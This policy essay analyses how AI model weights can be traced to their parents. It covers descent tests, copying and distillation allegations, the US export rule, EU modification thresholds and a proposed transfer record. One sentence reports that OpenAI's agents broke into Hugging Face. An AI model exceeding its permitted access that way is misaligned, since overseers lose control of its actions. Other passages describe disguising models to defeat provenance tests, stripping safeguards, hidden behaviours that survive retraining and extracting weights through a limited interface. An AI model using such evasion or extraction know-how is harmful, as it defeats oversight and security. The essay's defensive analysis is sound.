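A second test can remove most of the false matches if its errors have a different cause from the first test's. An investigator who knew the dangerous model's training order could run the palimpsestic test on the 2,500 flagged models. At a threshold of 0.001, only about two of the 2,000 false matches should remain. At $179 per model, this would cost about $450,000, compared with about $358 million to test all 2 million models. Another test based on how similar the models' answers are would help less, because two models with the same training data might well produce a false match on both tests.

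The result is also much stronger when there was already a reason to suspect a particular model. Suppose that other evidence suggests a 10 per cent chance that a company copied its model. With Stemma's error rates, a positive result raises this to about 91 per cent:

(0.10 × 0.878) ÷ (0.10 × 0.878 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.91.

If the same result came from a random search of the repository, the chance of copying would be about 2 per cent. A court would therefore need to know why the accuser tested that model and how many others it had tested first.

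### The accusation against Huawei

Huawei released the weights of its Pangu Pro MoE model on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. On 4 July, someone using the name HonestAGI posted an analysis that found an "extraordinary correlation" between Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The correlation was 0.927 for the distribution of weights in the models' attention layers, according to zhangxinyue (2025) on the news site TMTPost. HonestAGI also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice that Huawei had left in its public code.

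Huawei's research lab denied the next day that it had built Pangu by further training another company's model. It said it had trained Pangu from scratch on its own chips and had followed the relevant standards when referring to other developers' open-source code. Someone later deleted the analysis from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy. A former employee also claimed that Huawei had reused elements of Qwen, according to a news summary in ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025).

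To interpret the correlation of 0.927, which isn't a p-value, one needs to know how often independent models score that high. Two developers who use similar architectures and training settings might end up with similar distributions without sharing any weights. The copyright notice is good evidence that Huawei used some of Alibaba's code, but a developer can borrow code and then train new weights from random numbers. The employee's claim may be the most useful lead, since insiders helped expose illegal waste dumping too, but it would need supporting evidence.

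These reports justify an investigation but don't establish that Huawei copied Qwen's weights. The exact test couldn't settle the question because the models have different architectures (Pangu has 72 billion weights and Qwen 14 billion). Zhu and colleagues' robust test is designed for such cases, and both sets of weights were public. A convincing comparison would also include many unrelated models, to show what scores are normal for models with no shared ancestry.

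Even a very small p-value would leave some legal questions open. A comparison of weights can show that two models are related without showing which came first or whether both descend from a third, and it can't show whether the developer had permission. As evidence of a model's parent, Cisco accepts official documentation, verification of the saved weights, and third-party analysis that is peer-reviewed or widely cited. When the evidence is ambiguous, it treats the models as independent, because a false accusation has immediate consequences and other checks may still catch a missed link. That rule is sensible for a licensing dispute but would be a poor one for a safety recall, because warning the owner of an unaffected model does little harm and missing a dangerous model could do a lot.

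### Models altered to hide their origin

Most published accuracy figures come from tests on models whose developers openly named the base model. Researchers need to know a model's real parents to score a test, so it makes sense that Qiu and colleagues excluded models without an explicit record of their parents and that Zhang and colleagues favoured well-documented ones.

Researchers have tested deliberate evasion only to a limited extent. Zhu and colleagues simulated what they call a "somewhat strong" adversary by rebuilding individual parts of a fine-tuned model, and their robust test still linked the model to its parent every time. This is encouraging, but they couldn't try every possible alteration, so others might still defeat the test. The palimpsestic test's three weakest results came from models that had lost much of their quality, which suggests that escaping detection may require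 damaging the model. However, their developers probably weren't trying to hide the models' origins, and someone who was might do less damage.

Stemma assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model or its interface to evade the test. Its questions come mostly from one public set, and Zhang and colleagues suggest using private questions to make evasion harder. That would help, but it would also make the result harder for other researchers to check. A negative result from any of these tests is therefore weak evidence of independence when the developer had a strong reason to hide the parent model.

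### Distilled models

Distillation can hide the fact that one model derives from another, without any attempt to alter weights. In an advisory issued on 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation", according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They had allegedly extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. MeriTalk reports that the targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies recognise distillation as a legitimate research technique but object to how the companies used it, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*.

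Comparing weights would be the wrong way to check these allegations. If a company trained a model on Claude's answers, starting from its own random weights, Zhu and colleagues' test should find the two models independent, which would be correct by their definition. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the palimpsestic test on fine-tuned and merged models, so their results don't show whether a faint trace of the training order would survive distillation. Stemma's benchmark includes some distilled models, but Stemma's overall detection rate doesn't show how well it detects them.

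Similar answers would be ambiguous evidence, since a model might resemble Claude because its developer deliberately collected Claude's outputs or because the public web already contained many of them. The American companies' records of accounts and queries are probably better evidence because they can show who asked for what and when, though not what a customer later did with the answers.

Even Cisco's definition, which includes distillation, may not cover what the agencies describe. Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) explain in *Models don't have passports* that formal distillation from a teacher creates a provenance link, but training on synthetic data alone does not. A company that buys access to a model, saves millions of its answers and trains on them could plausibly be doing either. Any rule that applies to distilled models would need a clearer distinction between the two.

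### Models with more than one nationality

Chang and colleagues use the term "provenance entanglement" for models whose weights, teachers or training data come from several organisations and countries. Their example is Nemotron, a family of models that the American company NVIDIA built, some on Alibaba's Qwen weights, some on Meta's Llama weights and some on its own weights. NVIDIA also used Qwen models to generate training data.

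The researchers tested whether these origins were still detectable after NVIDIA's own training. They used Cisco's kit to compare the models' weights and a method from the company VAIL to compare their behaviour. For each Nemotron model, they counted how many Qwen models were among the 15 most similar models in Cisco's catalogue of 184 and the 100 most similar in VAIL's catalogue of 1,159.

| Origin of the Nemotron model's weights | Qwen share of neighbours, Cisco | Qwen share of neighbours, VAIL |
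|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| *Qwen's share of the whole catalogue* | *12.0%* | *14.9%* |

Both methods put the three groups in the expected order. The models with NVIDIA's own weights were no closer to Qwen than average in Cisco's comparison of weights, but they were closer than average in VAIL's comparison of behaviour. Training on Qwen's outputs could explain the difference, since it would affect behaviour without passing on any weights. Chang and colleagues mention this possibility but can't rule out chance or differences between the catalogues.

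These averages would be a poor way to identify a single model's origin. In VAIL's results, at least one Nemotron model built on Qwen had no Qwen models among its 100 nearest neighbours, while one with NVIDIA's own weights had 38. The researchers do not claim to have proved any individual model's ancestry, and they used NVIDIA's documentation to sort the models into groups.

The criticism of national labels doesn't depend much on the statistics. Judged by its publisher, a Nemotron model is American even if its weights came from Alibaba's Qwen, and so is Composer 2, which derives from Moonshot's Kimi. A rule based on the publisher's country would miss any fault that such a model inherited from Qwen or Kimi. It would also apply to a copy of Qwen that an American company runs on its own servers, even if Alibaba can't see the data or change the model. If Moonshot did distil American models, as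 the agencies allege, then Kimi and Composer 2 may also derive partly from those models, which makes it even harder to assign either one a single nationality.

Chang and colleagues argue that the evidence someone needs should depend on their concern. Someone worried about data reaching China needs to know who hosts and updates the model, while someone worried about hidden faults needs to know its lineage and test results. The publisher's country still matters for sanctions and legal jurisdiction. The distinction is sound, though VAIL, like Cisco, has a tool to promote.

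Developers could provide a bill of materials that lists base models, teachers and sources of synthetic data, and testers could use descent tests to catch inconsistencies and decide which models need a closer look. This should work fairly well for base models, since a tester can compare the weights with those of the declared parent. An undeclared teacher would be much harder to find, so that part of the list would depend mostly on the developer's honesty.

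## Legal duties on model weights: the US export rule and the EU rule for modified models

Even a conclusive provenance test has little effect unless a licence or a law requires somebody to act on the result. Meta relied on a licence in February 2023, when it released LLaMA, a family of language models, only to researchers it approved case by case. Within about a week, anyone could download the weights.

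### The LLaMA leak

The weights became public when someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Copies spread quickly over file-sharing networks, and one person asked Meta to add the link to its GitHub page, CyberScoop reported. Meta sent takedown notices to some sites but could not recall the copies.

Meta knew which researchers it had approved, so it had a list of suspects. The list could not show which of them had leaked the weights, because unmarked copies are identical. The people who downloaded the leaked files had signed nothing, so the approved researchers' promises did not bind them.

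Derivative models followed within weeks. Stanford researchers made Alpaca for less than $600 by fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the researchers held back Alpaca's weights while they discussed the matter with Meta, and calls it ironic that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers obeyed the rules. The makers of Vicuna, another derivative, at first published only the difference between their weights and Meta's (the Δ*W* of a fine-tune). Users had to add this to a copy of LLaMA, which they were supposed to get from Meta. This was a sensible way to respect the licence, but it worked just as well with a leaked copy.

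A duty on the first recipient therefore influenced people with a reputation to protect, even after the leak. It could have little effect on anyone else, so most of the effect of such a duty has to come before anyone makes the first unauthorised copy.

### The American export rule

In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, put the weights of the most heavily trained closed-weight models in a new category of controlled technology, 4E091. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) was meant to keep even one copy from reaching the wrong country, because the bureau reasoned that once weights were diverted, it would be difficult to stop them from spreading further.

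The rule applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, meaning individual additions and multiplications. For a simple network, the rule estimates the total as

6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training examples. For a language model, *D* is the number of tokens. The largest LLaMA had 65 billion weights and Meta trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives about 5.5 × 10²³ operations. This is about 180 times below the threshold, so the rule would not have covered LLaMA even before the leak.

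A company would have needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country. An exception covered recipients based in the United States or 18 allies, such as Japan and Germany, and their facilities in most other countries if those facilities met security conditions. The bureau would normally have refused a licence for recipients headquartered elsewhere.

The conditions were mostly about keeping the weights in one place. According to the regulatory text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025), companies would have had to store the weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave. Any connection fast enough to extract the weights within six months would have needed a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For files as large as Kimi K3's (1.56 terabytes), this would have applied to any connection faster than about 100 kilobytes a second, a speed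 slower than most home broadband.

The US export rule treated computer chips much more like hazardous waste than it treated model weights. Approved data centres had to establish "a positive chain of custody" for chips in transit, check them on arrival and report any theft or loss within 30 days. They also had to account for the chips at each facility twice a year. The rule required no similar count of copies of weights. This seems reasonable, since an inspector can count chips but not undeclared copies.

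### Fine-tunes and distilled models under 4E091

The rule counted all of a model's training, including later fine-tuning. If one company trained a closed-weight model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and a licensee added 6 × 10²⁴, the total of 1.01 × 10²⁶ would cross the threshold. A fine-tune of a model already above the threshold stayed above it, however little training was added. Quantising a foreign-made model did not exempt it either, because the text specifically included modified versions.

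The rule exempted published weights and most models derived from them. A company could download an open-weight model, train it further and keep the new weights private without an export licence, as long as the extra training stayed below a limit. In the Federal Register notice, this limit is 2 × 10²⁵ operations in the explanation at the front but 2.5 × 10²⁵ in the regulation itself. Both versions add an alternative of 25 per cent, whichever is higher, but the wording leaves it unclear what the 25 per cent is a share of. A company that added 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations might have been over the limit in the explanation but under the limit in the regulation, which would normally prevail.

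The rule also covered some distilled models. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data generated by another model (the teacher), the developer had to count the operations used to generate the data. If the teacher's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train the teacher. Suppose a company trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of them on answers from a closed-weight teacher that had taken 9 × 10²⁵ to train. The total would be at least 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the new model would need a licence even though it contained none of the teacher's weights.

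This is a clearer legal treatment of distillation than Cisco's definitions, but it depended on developers being honest about their training data. The rule would also have done little about the Chinese distillation that American agencies allege, because it put no new restrictions on access to models through apps and APIs, and a developer who published the distilled weights would have been exempt.

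### The case against the exemptions

*The open weight paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that the exemptions made the rule "largely symbolic". Models such as Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen were exempt as soon as their developers published the weights. The rule also exempted any closed-weight model less capable than the best published one, so each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models.

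The bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at the time, and it judged that open weights did more good than harm for now, partly because small research groups used them to study safety. It also saw no point in controlling a closed-weight model if a thief could download a better open one. I accept the essay's point about open weights, but I wouldn't call the rule symbolic, because it still controlled the models most worth stealing.

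Enforcement abroad was probably a bigger weakness. The rule applied to closed-weight models trained anywhere in the world on chips subject to American controls. The law firm Gibson Dunn's briefing *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) calls this scope "breathtaking" and doubts that the bureau could enforce such rules outside the United States, or that foreign developers would hear about this one.

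### Withdrawal without a replacement

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The department argued that the rule would burden American companies and offend countries outside the favoured group. Gibson Dunn had expected enough of the rule to survive to make it worth companies' while to start preparing. The licence requirement never took practical effect, so there is no evidence of how well it would have worked.

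The department promised a replacement, but no new licence requirement for weights seems to have appeared by late 2026. Older export controls still apply to sanctioned countries and to military uses, and the government has concentrated on chips. In August 2026 the White House briefed companies on a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. Park, writing for the news site Forkast, says the framework excludes open-weight models. If so, it has the same gap as the export rule and also lacks the rule's legal force.

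### What the EU requires developers to document

The EU's AI Act focuses more on what a developer tells the businesses that build on its model. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to keep documentation for these businesses and give regulators documentation on request. The required information includes the model's intended tasks, architecture, size and licence, and the type and origin of its training data.

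The EU's voluntary code of practice adds a form on which the developer lists any earlier general-purpose models it modified to make the new one. The developer also provides evidence of authenticity where available, such as a hash of the files. A completed form would contain much of what a signed statement linking child to parent needs. Unlike a waste manifest, the form doesn't need the recipient's signature, and the developer gets no notice of where the model goes next.

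The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who has these duties. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the developer must also evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

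Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties if they meet conditions that include publishing the weights and information about the architecture and use. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose a systemic risk. It spares small research groups some paperwork, but open-source models are the ones strangers are most likely to modify, and the weights don't come with a list of training data. Requiring developers to name the base model would add very little work.

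### The one-third line

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become a provider too, with the duties of a developer. According to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, this happens if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the compute (the number of operations) used to train the original model.

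If training the original model took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 10²⁴. A company that fine-tunes the model with 10²² operations uses one hundredth of that amount, so it does not become a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that businesses making small modifications "should not be unduly burdened".

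A modifier who exceeds the one-third threshold has to document only the modification, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). This is sensible because the fine-tuner knows its own data and settings but may know little about the original training. It works less well if the original developer was exempt and documented nothing. The threshold applies only to outsiders. If the original developer trains its own model further, the result counts as the same model, however much compute it uses.

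Many developers do not reveal their training compute. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that a modifier who neither knows nor can estimate the figure should use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. In the example, the threshold would fall from 10²⁴ to about 3.3 × 10²², a roughly thirtyfold drop. A fine-tune using 5 × 10²² operations would then exceed the threshold, though it would be well below it if the developer had disclosed its compute, so modifiers have a good reason to ask for the figure.

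### Whether small changes add up

The test, as Freshfields describes it, compares one modification with one original model. The description does not mention adding up the compute used by successive companies. Suppose three companies modify the example model one after another, each using 9 × 10²³ operations. Together they use 2.7 × 10²⁴, or 90 per cent of the original compute, but none of them exceeds the threshold of 10²⁴.

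The threshold could even rise with each modification. If each company treats the version it received as the original, and adds just under a third of the compute already used to train it, the total grows by almost a third each time. After three rounds, the total is about 2.4 times the starting figure, so the modifiers have contributed more than half of the training compute without any of them becoming a provider.

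The Commission could still decide that the last company in the chain had significantly changed the model, because its guidelines are not binding and it says it will always need to assess individual cases. It should certainly add up several runs by the same company, since otherwise a company could easily avoid the rule by splitting one large fine-tune into four. For separate companies, it may be more practical to make each one pass on the running total of compute. The American rule counted compute cumulatively, but a company could apply that method only if it knew how much training the earlier ones had done.

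Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start fining providers of general-purpose models in August 2026, by up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned delays for high-risk AI systems. The one-third threshold is in the guidelines, not the Act, so the Commission can change it without new legislation.

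### What training compute misses

The Commission chose compute because it is a single number that developers can estimate fairly easily, though it acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Compute may be good enough for deciding who should fill in forms, but it is a much worse way to decide whether a modified model is dangerous or still descends from its base.

The stripped version of Zhipu's model shows the first problem. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the estimated $4,400 buys about 3 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 1/300 of the threshold in the example above. Removing a model's safeguards could well change its systemic risk significantly, so the Commission might argue that the modifier had become a provider anyway. The FAQ's emphasis on the one-third threshold would make that argument harder.

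Merging is another gap, because averaging two models uses no training compute, yet the merged model might combine one model's hacking skills with the other's low refusal rate. The one-third test also has no rule for choosing which of the two original models to measure against.

For Composer 2, by contrast, Anysphere used about three times as much compute as Moonshot had used for Kimi, according to Cursor. That is nine times the one-third threshold, so Anysphere would count as the provider of a new model if it offered Composer 2 in the EU, but a recall for a fault in Kimi's weights would still have to include Composer 2.

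### California's definition of a derivative

California's legislature tried a definition based on copying in SB 1047, a 2024 safety bill. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Its "covered model derivatives" included unmodified copies, copies with changes other than fine-tuning, copies combined with other software, and fine-tunes using up to 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Someone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model with at least that much compute would have made a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties.

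Below that line, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent its model's derivatives from causing critical harm and to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace a derivative's actions back to that derivative. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down only the copies and derivatives they controlled, so they would not have needed to be able to shut down open-weight copies controlled by others.

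Critics such as the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that developers would be less willing to release open weights if they had to answer for other people's changes. The objection is serious because Meta could hardly have supervised everyone who downloaded LLaMA. The reply is that only the original developer can test, before release, how easily someone could remove the safeguards. Waste laws also keep a factory liable after its drums of waste have left, although a factory can choose its carrier and a developer can't choose who downloads open weights.

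Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

The following table shows how each rule would treat a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model with 10²² operations.

| Rule | Base model | Result for the fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| US export rule (withdrawn) | Closed weights, above 10²⁶ | Needs an export licence, like the base |
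| US export rule (withdrawn) | Published weights | No licence |
| EU guidelines | General-purpose, 3 × 10²⁴ | Fine-tuner is normally not a provider |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Above 10²⁶ and $100 million | Original developer keeps its duties |

The two rules that would have kept a small fine-tune within the law's reach both failed to take effect.

### Current American laws and bills

California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning towards it, but it drops the category of covered derivatives. A company that fine-tunes another developer's model is not a "frontier developer" unless it uses that much compute itself. In practice, the law applies to a few large laboratories and leaves out almost everyone who modifies their models.

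SB 53 addresses custody by requiring large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft. But a theft of weights counts as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. By contrast, an American factory must file an exception report for missing waste whether or not the waste has hurt anyone. The EU's code of practice is closer to the waste rule. It calls for developers of models with systemic risk to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days.

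The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further on distillation, covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The negotiators had not published a text, so it was unclear whether "model" would include a fine-tune made by someone other than the original developer. A power to block releases would do little about derivatives of weights that are already public, because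 their makers can upload them without asking anyone.

Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing AI models to another bill, the FRONTIER Act, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Containment could help keep weights and agents inside a laboratory, but it does not help anyone trace a model's descendants. The proposed disclosure rules for Chinese models would help more with tracing, since they concern what a product is built on.

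The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, it could remove California's requirement that large developers publish how they protect their weights, and it might not replace that requirement with a federal one.

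## A transfer record for model weights, worked through four situations

American and European lawmakers have paid much more attention to what developers document than to where copies of their weights go. A form modelled on the waste manifest could fill part of that gap, but its usefulness would be limited because computer files, unlike drums of solvent, can be copied.

### What copying changes

If a factory sends twenty drums and the receiving site counts fourteen, six are missing. A regulator can work this out without knowing anything about the journey, because drums don't multiply on the road:

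sent = received + lost.

California relied on this sum when it matched manifests by computer, and England will rely on it once carriers start recording what they collect.

Adding up quantities can't account for weights as it does for waste, because a developer that sends its files to a cloud company still has them. If an engineer at the cloud company then copies them to a portable drive, both companies' records remain accurate and agree with each other, but neither shows the third copy. The exception report, which a factory files when it gets no confirmation of delivery, is also much less useful for weights, because the danger is an extra copy, and making one doesn't leave anyone waiting for confirmation. A missing confirmation may mean that a factory's drums are lying in a field, but for a developer it probably means that the connection dropped and the files can be sent again.

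Dangerous pathogens are a closer match in this respect, because a laboratory can grow more of a bacterium from a single vial. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes how the US Federal Select Agent Program handles them. Laboratories must register which agents they hold, who has access and what security they use. Inspectors check this information, and key staff undergo background checks. Regulators of weights could likewise focus less on counting copies and more on the people and machines that can make them.

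The motives also differ, since people dump waste to save money but steal or share closed weights because the weights are valuable. A developer will therefore pay for guards and alarms that no factory would buy for spent solvent. But dumped waste is evidence that a hiker or a road crew can often find, whereas a thief keeps the weights and has every reason to hide them.

Files are easier to track than waste in some other ways. Nobody has to estimate their quantity or take a sample, and a recipient who hashes them can tell immediately whether they match the sender's list. E-Manifest, by contrast, accepted entries for implausible loads of nearly a million tons.

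The sender can also mark each recipient's copy. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* mentions watermarks in the weights, which can identify a copy even after someone modifies it. Watermarks in the text a model generates would be less useful, because anyone who runs the model can switch off the software that adds them, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* explains. If Meta had given each approved researcher a differently marked LLaMA, the leaked files might have led back to the leaker. How well such marks survive fine-tuning is still a research question, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

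### An illustrative record

The form below is an illustration, and no government requires it. It records a developer sending a quantised copy of its closed-weight model to a cloud company.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| File hashes | One for each file, and one for the whole list |
| Sender | The developer, with its signature |
| Recipient | The cloud company, at two named data centres |
| People with access | Job roles, and the number of people in each |
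| Permitted use | Answering customers' queries; no fine-tuning or onward transfer |
| Parent model | Hash of the full-precision original |
| Modification | Quantised to four bits, with the settings used |
| Confirmation of receipt | Cloud company hashes the files and signs within 24 hours |
| Exception report | Due within 72 hours of a missing confirmation, a failed count or signs of an unrecorded copy |

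The deadlines can be much shorter than the 60 days American waste producers get, because nobody has to wait for a lorry or the post. At one gigabyte a second, the cloud company could hash files as large as Kimi K3's in 26 minutes.

The exception report has two triggers that a waste regulator wouldn't need, a failed count and signs of an unrecorded copy. A count fails if someone finds a copy that isn't on the record, or can't find one that is. Signs of an unrecorded copy include a large, unexplained transfer out of the data centre. Unlike a developer under California's SB 53, either company would have to report these even if nobody has been hurt.

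Part of this already works inside single organisations. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which covers further training of DeepSeek's V4 models, describes five stages: two rounds of training, conversion of the files, deployment and testing. Each stage produces a manifest that is stored with the files and copied to a central registry, so someone who receives only the files can still see where they came from. But both copies come from the same organisation, so comparing them would expose accidental errors more readily than deliberate falsification. A transfer record therefore needs a second signature from someone with different interests.

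### Registries and licensed hosts

Published proposals cover parts of such a system. McKernon and colleagues want each government to keep a registry of the most capable models. Developers would register a model's size, training compute, data, test results and security before deploying it, and would review the entry twice a year. Those that didn't comply would pay a percentage of their annual turnover. Companies that use these models would have to verify that the developer had registered them. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank, had already suggested a registry for models slightly more capable than GPT-4. It argued that registration would separate companies willing to follow a narrow rule from those that deserved closer scrutiny.

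The duty on users is the most promising part, because applications for carrier registration in England more than doubled once waste sites had to ask for registration numbers. The Carnegie Endowment's dividing line seems less reliable. A regulator can scrutinise unregistered companies only if it knows they exist, and most of the waste producers in GAO's cases had never registered.

A registry of models resembles EPA's list of identification numbers and doesn't track copies. The transfer record would do that, as the manifest does for waste shipments. McKernon and colleagues would let developers group models into families and keep full information only on the most capable ones. That saves work, but a version without safeguards may be no more capable than the original and still be more likely to help with an attack. A family entry could easily omit that version, so developers should have to report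 such versions separately.

A hosting licence would go further. The host, a business that runs other people's weights on its machines, would take the place of the carrier. It would also do the receiving site's job, because it can keep and run weights for a year, while a carrier may have the solvent for an afternoon. To keep its licence, the host would have to file transfer records, check its customers and admit inspectors.

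McKernon and colleagues don't want licensing in their registry, so a hosting licence would need a separate justification. A hosting licence would still be narrower than some options in *Policy Approaches*, from NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department. These include government approval of a model's licence before release, and rules on who may run a model, fine-tune it or build it into other products. Private contracts, such as the Kimi K3 licence, already do some of what a hosting licence would do.

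Cloud companies could also check customers who bring their own models. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. But running a model takes far less computing than training it, so a check meant to catch stolen or altered models would have to cover many more customers.

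### Closed weights at a cloud partner

If a developer placed its closed weights with a cloud company, the developer would file the record as sender and the cloud company would countersign it. There might be few such transfers. In 2023 OpenAI said it gave the weights of its proprietary models to nobody outside the company except Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

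Inside the data centre, the cloud company may load the same weights onto thousands of servers, and a form for each would be pointless. If the stored files are encrypted, a server can't use them without a key. The two companies could therefore record only the storage sites and log every server that receives a key.

The developer also has to know about its own copies. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts and set out five levels of security for weights. At level 2, researchers may make copies that nobody tracks, as long as the company prevents or regularly searches for copies that break its security rules. At level 3, the company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and employees can't simply make another copy. They work through software that doesn't let them read the files directly.

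That software needs careful design. RAND points out that someone could extract the whole model by repeatedly running a function that returns only one weight at a time. At a million weights a second, copying Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take about a month. A developer at level 3 could sign a transfer record with some confidence, but one at level 2 might not know how many copies it was signing for.

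A false record would have to get past both the developer, which wants to know about every copy, and the cloud company, which wants to avoid blame for a leak. From level 2 upwards, RAND recommends logs that staff can add to but not edit, and an auditor could compare these with the record. The logs might not show someone walking out with a disk, so unannounced counts and covert tests, like those with trackers in old monitors, would still be useful.

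The field for people with access covers a question that has already caused an argument. In *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, Habryka argued that Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, yet executives at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could send such a team to the machines that run its models. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the company applied the same security standard in cloud environments. A colleague added that the version of the policy in force at the time excluded "sophisticated insiders", and took this to include people at partner companies.

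Habryka estimated that this definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, when readers of the policy would have expected 50 to 100. The colleague doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. Theft by a cloud partner seems unlikely. Habryka estimated a chance of about 6 per cent that one of the three would think an attempt worthwhile within a year. But outsiders had no agreed count of the people who could access the weights, and a transfer record would provide one.

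The paperwork would be cheap. If a developer had three cloud partners with ten storage sites each and counted the copies at each site twice a year, it would need 60 counts. If each count took two people a day, the total would be 120 working days, about half of one employee's year. The security would cost far more, but the developer has its own reasons to pay for much of it.

### A product built on a declared open-weight model

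If Cursor's maker or a similar company sells a product built on an open-weight model and says so, the seller would file the record. Nobody would sign as sender, because the model's developer doesn't know who has downloaded the weights. The seller could hash its download, match the hash to the developer's published list, and then describe its own changes.

If another business hosts the product's model, it could provide the second signature. Fireworks AI hosted Kimi for Cursor, so it could presumably have confirmed where Composer 2 came from. If the seller runs the model on its own servers, there is no outside host to sign, and customers would have to rely on contract terms, insiders and provenance tests. Those tests work well on ordinary fine-tunes that nobody has disguised.

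Chang and colleagues suggest that buyers ask for a model bill of materials and combine it with technical checks in proportion to the risk. They also cite experiments in which researchers planted hidden behaviours in models, some of which survived further training. Not every fault will persist, but a seller can't assume that retraining has made the parent model irrelevant.

At four hours each, the first records for DoorDash's 25 Chinese model families would take 100 hours, or less if software filled in the hashes. The company might worry more about competitors learning which supplier it chose. Buyers need the parent's name and a general description of the changes, so the seller could show its detailed settings and data only to a regulator. The duty would be worth the effort here because the seller is easy to find, already knows the parent, and has customers who could sue over a false record.

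### An altered model uploaded under a new name

Suppose someone strips the safeguards from an open-weight model, renames it and uploads it from an anonymous account. The uploader ought to file a record but almost certainly won't, so the repository would have to report the model, as an American waste site must report a lorryload that arrives without a manifest.

The repository could compare each upload with a list of models whose derivatives are especially dangerous. Suppose the list has 20 models, and the test wrongly links 1 per cent of unrelated pairs, as Stemma did. With about 3,000 uploads a day, as on Hugging Face, the repository would make 60,000 comparisons and get roughly 600 false matches. At five minutes each, checking them would take 50 hours of staff time a day. A large company could pay staff to do that, but a site run by volunteers probably couldn't. The repository would also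 have to combine each adapter with its base model before testing the result.

An uploader could alter the model until the test failed, or go to a repository that doesn't test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes provenance methods as possible to get around but still informative in many cases. These methods seem worth using here as long as a match leads to a label and not an automatic deletion. A note that a model appears to derive from Zhipu's, and that its uploader has named no parent, would warn the next user and do limited harm if it was wrong. The repository should also take tips from the public, since tips exposed far more illegal dumping than manifests did.

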